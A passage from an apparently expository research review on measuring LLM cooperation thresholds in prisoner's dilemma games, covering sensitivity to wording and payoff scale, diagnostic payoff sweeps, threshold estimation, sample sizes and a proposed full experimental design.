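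Polachek and colleagues also rewrote the instructions to describe the same game more abstractly, with options called A and B. GPT-4 and Gemini then cooperated slightly less, while GPT-3.5's answers changed considerably. Pal and colleagues found that adding a single sentence, such as a request to think about winning, changed the strategies of several newer models.

Such results have led to calls for routine checks. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* describes tests that change the persona format, the framing and the players' memory while keeping the game fixed. With 30 simulations per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two cooperation rates can reach 25 points. An audit of that size would detect an effect like Grok's but could easily miss one like Claude's, so passing it would not show that a model's threshold is stable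 to within a few points.

### People are sensitive to wording too

Defenders of cooperation thresholds can reply that human experiments have similar problems. When Gächter and colleagues gave each person a single game, the labels A and B mattered more than any payoff. They could still measure the effect of the payoffs because they varied the labels separately. Experimenters can do the same with models by randomising the wording, the labels and the order of the games.

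Human responses to stakes also vary between studies. Polachek and colleagues cite a 1968 experiment in which people defected more when the stakes were higher. They also cite two studies of *Golden Balls*, a television show with a similar game, in which contestants cooperated less when prizes were larger. But in *Friend or Foe?*, another such show, prize size had no important effect.

People still have a reason to treat the two games differently, because 400 yen buys more than 100, whereas a model gains nothing from a penalty of 0.02 instead of 2. Human responses to stakes are also usually modest and tend to go in the same direction in a given game, but the five models often moved in opposite directions.

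Unlike GPT-3.5, whose response was flat, some later models clearly respond to incentives, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did when they had to give up more to cooperate. A model can respond to both incentives and number size, so sensitivity to one doesn't rule out a threshold in the other.

It may also be possible to measure the effect of number size and subtract it. In the 2026 scaling study, repeating part of the experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at four scaling factors gave rates that differed from the original ones by 0.2 to 3.8 points, so the effect is not random noise. An experimenter could multiply all the payoffs by different factors, see how much cooperation changes, and compare that with the change in a payoff sweep.

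Subtracting the effect of number size works only if that effect is the same throughout the sweep, and the scaling study gives reason to doubt that it is. The same change in size raised GPT's cooperation in English and lowered it in French, and it reversed the effect of the persona in Claude and Gemini. So a correction measured with one prompt could make another prompt's results less accurate. Using only whole numbers of similar size would avoid much of the problem for four of the five models, but not for Grok.

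## Sweeps that would tell the four explanations apart

At a single set of payoffs, all four explanations can produce the same cooperation rate. They differ in how that rate should change when an experimenter changes one feature of the game. Five sweeps cover the main differences:

| Sweep | Concern for the partner | Calculation | Imitation of people | Wording and number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
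| Raise T in a single round | Cooperates up to some T | Defects at every T, unless it expects the partner to choose as it does | Little change if it sees one game, a fall if it sees several | Depends on labels and order |
| Raise δ, payoffs fixed | Threshold moves, with some cooperation left in single rounds | Threshold moves, with no cooperation in single rounds | Threshold moves, but cooperation needs a higher K | Reacts to the mention of future rounds, not to δ |
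| Raise T and S together, K fixed | Depends on what it expects of the partner | Depends on what it expects of the partner | A fall if it sees several games | No link to expectations |
| Multiply all payoffs | No change | No change | No change, or a small fall if the payoffs are money | Changes |
| Raise T in a single round after the partner has cooperated | Cooperates up to some T | Defects at every T | Returns cooperation less often as T rises | Depends on wording |

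### Raising temptation in a single round

A threshold in single-round games would be evidence against pure calculation, but a selfish model may also cooperate if it expects its partner to make the same choice.

Raising T alone would also show which threshold for cooperation such a model uses. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Qwen 3.5 27B worked out that it should cooperate if its similarity to the partner was above (P − S)/(R − S). In one reply, Gemini 3 Flash used (T − R)/(T − P) instead. Both formulas give 50% for the payoffs in that experiment (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0). They also agree in the versions with a larger reward for mutual cooperation, because T rose by the same amount as R. If only T were raised, to 3.5, the first formula would still give 50%, but the second would give 60%.

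A model that imitates people should react to T mainly when it sees all the games in one conversation.

### Changing how long the game lasts

For a selfish player, cooperation is risk dominant when K is at least 1 − δ, so the threshold in K should fall as the game gets longer. Concern for the partner lowers the threshold further. A player that adds a share α of its partner's payoff to its own turns R into (1 + α)R, P into (1 + α)P, T into T + αS and S into S + αT. This multiplies R − P by 1 + α and T − S by 1 − α, so the condition becomes

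K ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − α)/(1 + α)

With α = 1/3, the threshold is half the selfish one. The last column of the table gives the K at which human cooperation crosses 50%, estimated from the rates that Kasberger and colleagues compiled:

| δ | Selfish player | Player with α = 1/3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | no clear value |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | above 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | about 0.34 |
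| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 0.25 |

People need a higher K than the selfish player does, and the player with α = 1/3 needs a lower one. This sweep is especially useful for telling concern for the partner apart from imitation of people, because they move the threshold in opposite directions. The human values are rough, though, and come from games that varied R but not T.

On the fourth view, a model may react to the mention of future rounds but ignore how likely they are. Pal and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the same answers whether the game had a 1% or a 50% chance of ending after each round. An experimenter therefore needs to test at least three values of δ and a single-round game.

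The history of play must also stay the same. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave models identical records of past rounds and changed only the instructions. The models' choices depended on whether the prompt described a final round or one that more rounds might follow. Differences in earlier rounds cannot explain that result, but comparing only two conditions doesn't show whether the models would respond to the size of δ.

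### Raising T and S together

Raising T and S by the same amount while R and P stay fixed leaves K unchanged, but increases greed and reduces fear. Defection becomes more attractive if the partner cooperates, and cooperation becomes more attractive if the partner defects. A player that expects its partner to cooperate with probability q should therefore cooperate less as T and S rise if q is above 1/2, and more if q is below 1/2.

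This holds for any α below 1, because concern for the partner multiplies both effects by 1 + α. It also holds for a player that feels guilty about being ahead, since the gap T − S doesn't change. The sweep therefore shows whether greed or fear matters more to a player, which depends on what it expects its partner to do and not on how much it cares about the partner. Asking the model how likely its partner is to cooperate would help check this. If its answer doesn't match its response to the sweep, neither concern for the partner nor guilt about being ahead explains its choices well.

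Experiments with people disagree on whether greed matters more than fear. According to Gächter and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues (2001) changed R and P while keeping T and S fixed, and found that greed and fear had similar effects. Ahn and colleagues found that greed had a larger effect. In both experiments, people learned the result of each game before playing the next, which could have changed their expectations.

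### Multiplying every payoff

Neither calculation nor concern for the partner predicts an effect here. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* notes that this prediction holds only if the player cares about nothing except the stated payoffs. Imitation could produce a small decline if the payoffs are sums of money. Only the fourth view predicts large changes, or changes in opposite directions in different models.

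The evidence on models is mixed. The scaling study found large effects in some models, but in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, multiplying the payoffs by 3 and by 10 made no qualitative difference to how five models responded to similarity. The two results are compatible because the second experiment used only whole numbers, whereas most of the large changes in the scaling study involved decimals. The second experiment also had only ten replies per setting, too few to detect moderate effects.

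Leaving out the numbers doesn't solve the problem, because when the same experimenters described only how each player ranked the outcomes, the models made up payoffs, usually the standard ones. Wording had a larger effect on Gemma 4 31B. It reached full cooperation at a similarity of 60% to 80%, but when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, it cooperated only at 0% difference. A threshold that depends this much on wording is poor evidence of either concern or calculation.

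### Telling the model what its partner has done

If the model is told that its partner has already cooperated, there is no uncertainty about the partner's move. Similarity stops mattering too, because the model's choice no longer provides any information about the partner's. In a single round, a selfish player should then defect at every T. If the model instead cooperates up to some T, that limit gives its α or β without any assumption about the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating.

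The same sweep with a partner who has defected distinguishes concern from guilt. A guilty player defects at every T, while a player concerned for its partner should cooperate more as T rises. When the partner has cooperated, the concerned player should instead cooperate less as T rises.

A model may also return a favour without caring about its partner's payoff in general. To test this, an experimenter could tell the model that a random draw made its partner's choice. A model that cares only about payoffs should cooperate just as often, while one that rewards good intentions should cooperate less.

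The sequential games of Baader and colleagues provide a human benchmark. Bauer and colleagues tested models with only one set of payoffs, so the T at which GPT-4 would stop returning cooperation is unknown. Pal and colleagues told models what the partner had done in the previous round, but the models still had to guess what it would do next.

### Estimating a threshold

A common way to estimate a threshold is to fit a logistic curve to the cooperation rates. For a sweep over T, the curve is

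p(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(T − m)))

Here p is the cooperation rate and m is the midpoint, the value of T at which p is 50%. The slope b measures how sharply cooperation falls as T rises. At the midpoint, the rate falls by b/4 for each point of T, and it drops from 90% to 10% over about 4.4/b points. Cooperation rises with K, so b has the opposite sign in a sweep over K.

This curve assumes that cooperation goes from 100% to 0%, but human groups often don't cover that range. Among the students of Gächter and colleagues, for example, the rate stayed between 8% and 75% because some students never switched. The midpoint of those limits is about 42%, so the curve may not be steepest where it crosses 50%. A curve with an upper and a lower limit fits such data better, but the experimenter should still report where it crosses 50%.

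A midpoint does not always exist:

- If every rate is above or below 50%, the data give only a bound, such as "above T = 97".
- If the rate barely changes, the fitted midpoint may lie far outside the range tested and means nothing.
- If the rate crosses 50% more than once, no single midpoint describes the curve.
- If every reply cooperates at one step and defects at the next, any midpoint between the two fits equally well. The experimenter should report the interval.

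A shallow slope also makes a midpoint uncertain. Liu and colleagues measured how often small open models paid a cost to provide a benefit for their whole group, when one volunteer was enough to provide it. As the cost rose from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit, volunteering by models trained on example conversations fell from 52% to 42%. A straight line through the four measured rates crosses 50% at a cost of about 27%. If every rate were 3 points higher, the crossing would move to about 49%.

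### How many replies a sweep needs

At a cooperation rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error with n independent replies is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). The margin on the difference between two rates is about 1.4 times larger:

| Replies per setting | Margin on one rate | Margin on a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points |
| 20 | ±22 points | ±31 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |

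*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* has 10 replies per setting, Liu and colleagues drew 20 for each single-round game, and Pal and colleagues collected 50 for each question. These samples are large enough to detect a jump from 100% to 0%, but too small to detect a change like the 11-point fall that Gächter and colleagues found among workers who saw several values of T. An 80% chance of detecting a change of that size would require about 320 replies at each of two values of T.

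The formula gives a margin of zero when every reply is the same, which is misleading. Affonso recommends the Wilson interval for rates near 0% or 100%. For 50 cooperative replies out of 50, that interval runs from 93% to 100%.

Choices from the same game are not independent. Claude Opus 4.6's overall cooperation rate of 71.5% comes from 720 choices in 72 games. If those choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. It is about 8 points when calculated from the variation between games, so the 720 choices carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

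### How close published sweeps come

Affonso's experiment comes closest to a sweep of T alone, because three of its games differ only in T, but the paper reports only pooled rates. It describes the T = 7 game as following a variation of K by Akata and colleagues, but gives no results by K.

The full dataset is public, so anyone can calculate the rate for each game. For the larger models those rates would be imprecise, because each model played each prisoner's dilemma only once against each of 13 fixed strategies. If results vary between games as much as Opus 4.6's did overall, the margin of error on a rate from 13 games is about 18 points. Fontana and colleagues list their fixed payoffs as a limitation.

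The games in two experiments on repeated play can be ordered by K after the fact. In the games that Kasberger and colleagues ran, GPT-3.5's cooperation hardly changed with K. In the cost sweep by Pal and colleagues, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had a threshold for opening with cooperation at a cost where the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

Liu and colleagues ran a broader set of payoff sweeps on seven families of small open models. Each family has a base model trained only to predict text, a version trained on example conversations, and a version then trained on preferences or rewards. Three copies of the same model played 200 rounds, with a stated 99% chance of another round each time. In one game, a player could pay a cost to give a benefit to each of the other two. The experimenters lowered the total benefit per point paid, with these average cooperation rates when the models could see up to 40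 past rounds:

| Benefit per point paid | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 54% | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| Trained on conversations | 16% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Further trained on preferences or rewards | 12% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

None of these curves has a midpoint. The sweep also can't test for calculation, because the GRIM strategy can sustain cooperation at all four values. Even at 1.1, a player who defects saves the cost once but loses a tenth of it in each of the 99 expected later rounds. Defecting would give a higher expected payoff only if the benefit fell below about 1.01, so a sweep needs to include values on both sides of that threshold.

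If models learn people's response to payoffs from text, as the imitation view holds, base models should already show it. In a public-goods game, where players contribute to a shared pool, halving each player's return per unit contributed from 0.8 to 0.4 reduced cooperation by 3 points in the base models and by about 10 in both later versions. This suggests that later training produced much of the response to payoffs. However, base models are poor at following instructions, so their cooperation rates near 50% may partly reflect random answers. The figures are also averages over seven models, and a flat average can hide models that respond in opposite ways.

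### Comparing a model's rate with a human rate

A human cooperation rate of 50% means that half of the people cooperated, whereas a model's rate of 50% means that one system cooperated in half of its replies to the same prompt. Sampling more people improves the estimate for a population. More replies improve the estimate only for that model and prompt, and don't show how the model would respond to a different wording.

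The slope of a model's curve also depends on its sampling settings. For a one-word answer, lowering the temperature makes the curve steeper but leaves the midpoint in place, because both options are equally likely there at any temperature. Liu and colleagues also limited sampling to the most likely words that together reach 80% probability. With one-word answers, this would turn any cooperation rate above 80% into 100%, although their models wrote a reason first. Midpoints are therefore easier to compare with human results than slopes are.

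Experimenters should have models and people play the same number of games. Comparing a model's separate replies with the choices of people who played eight games could produce a difference unrelated to cooperation.

In repeated games, cooperation depends on how many past rounds models can see. When Liu and colleagues showed models up to 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation fell by about 8 points in models trained on conversations, 11 points in those trained further, and only about 1 point in base models.

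Players should also have the same information about their partner. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told the model that its neighbours were humans, as they had been in the original experiment, whereas Pal and colleagues wrote "another agent". People cooperate less with a program than with another person, so a model that takes "another agent" to mean a program may defect more for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

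Models also receive no real payment. People who play only for points would be a fairer comparison group, although they may take an unpaid game less seriously.

### A complete sweep

The following design keeps R = 60, P = 30 and S = 10, and raises T from 62 to 97. All the payoffs are two-digit whole numbers, and every game meets both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The third and fourth columns show how much concern or guilt a player needs to return cooperation in a single round. The last two show what a selfish player who follows risk dominance would do in a repeated game:

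| T | K | α needed | β needed | Selfish choice, δ = 0.5 | Selfish choice, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 67 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 72 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.19 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 77 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.25 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 82 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.31 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 87 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.35 | Defect | Defect |
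| 92 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.39 | Defect | Defect |
| 97 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.43 | Defect | Defect |

The experimenter would use these payoffs in six series:

| Series | Settings |
|---|---|
| Single round, both players choose at once | 8 |
| Single round, the partner has cooperated | 8 |
| Single round, the partner has defected | 8 |
| First round of a repeated game with δ = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 | 24 |
| First round with δ = 0.5 and K = 0.5, where T and S are 70 and 10, 75 and 15, 80 and 20, or 85 and 25 | 4 |
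| First round with δ = 0.6, all payoffs multiplied by 0.1 and by 10 | 16 |

The repeated games use only the first choice because later play between copies of a model distorts the curve. Suppose each copy cooperates in the first round with probability p and then plays GRIM. The copies keep cooperating only if both cooperate in the first round, which happens with probability p². Later cooperation therefore drops below 50% once p falls below about 71%, so the threshold would appear at a lower T than the one where p crosses 50%.

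With 400 replies per setting, the 68 settings need 27,200 replies from each model. At the 1.5 cents or so per choice that Affonso reports for Claude Opus 4.6, this would cost roughly $400, or more if the model reasons at length. The prompt should use neutral option names and should not tell the model to maximise its points.

The 400 replies should come from 20 versions of the prompt that differ in labels, order and phrasing, with 20 replies to each. If the versions' cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average rate is about 8 points instead of 5. Using the same versions at every T makes the estimated differences between settings more precise, because each version's general effect on cooperation cancels out.

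A selfish model that calculates should defect throughout the single-round series. It should switch from cooperating to defecting at about T = 70 when δ is 0.5 and T = 85 when δ is 0.6, and cooperate at every T when δ is 0.75. If a model imitates people, its cooperation rate should stay below 50% at every T when δ is 0.5, and fall close to 50% only at the highest T when δ is 0.75.

Suppose instead that a model returns a partner's cooperation in a single round until T reaches 85. This implies α = 0.5 or β = 0.33. Concern for the partner should also make the model cooperate with a known defector once T is above 70, whereas guilt should never do so.

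In the series with K fixed at 0.5, a selfish player should cooperate in all four games if it thinks its partner is more likely to cooperate than defect, and defect in all four otherwise. The difference in expected payoff between the two choices shrinks as T and S rise, so if a model's replies vary, its cooperation rate should move towards 50%, falling if it expects cooperation and rising if it expects defection.

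If multiplying the payoffs moves the δ = 0.6 threshold by more than 15 points of T, the size of the numbers affects that model's threshold as much as raising δ from 0.5 to 0.6 affects a selfish player's. The experimenter should then report the range of thresholds across scales and prompt versions instead of a single value.

To match people who play several games, the experimenter should also put the eight single-round games into one conversation, in random order and without revealing any results. Running both versions with people, using the same text and payoffs, would give human thresholds for comparison. Gächter and colleagues had about 200 people for each game in their study where each person played only one, so a margin of error of about 7 percentage points is realistic for the human results.
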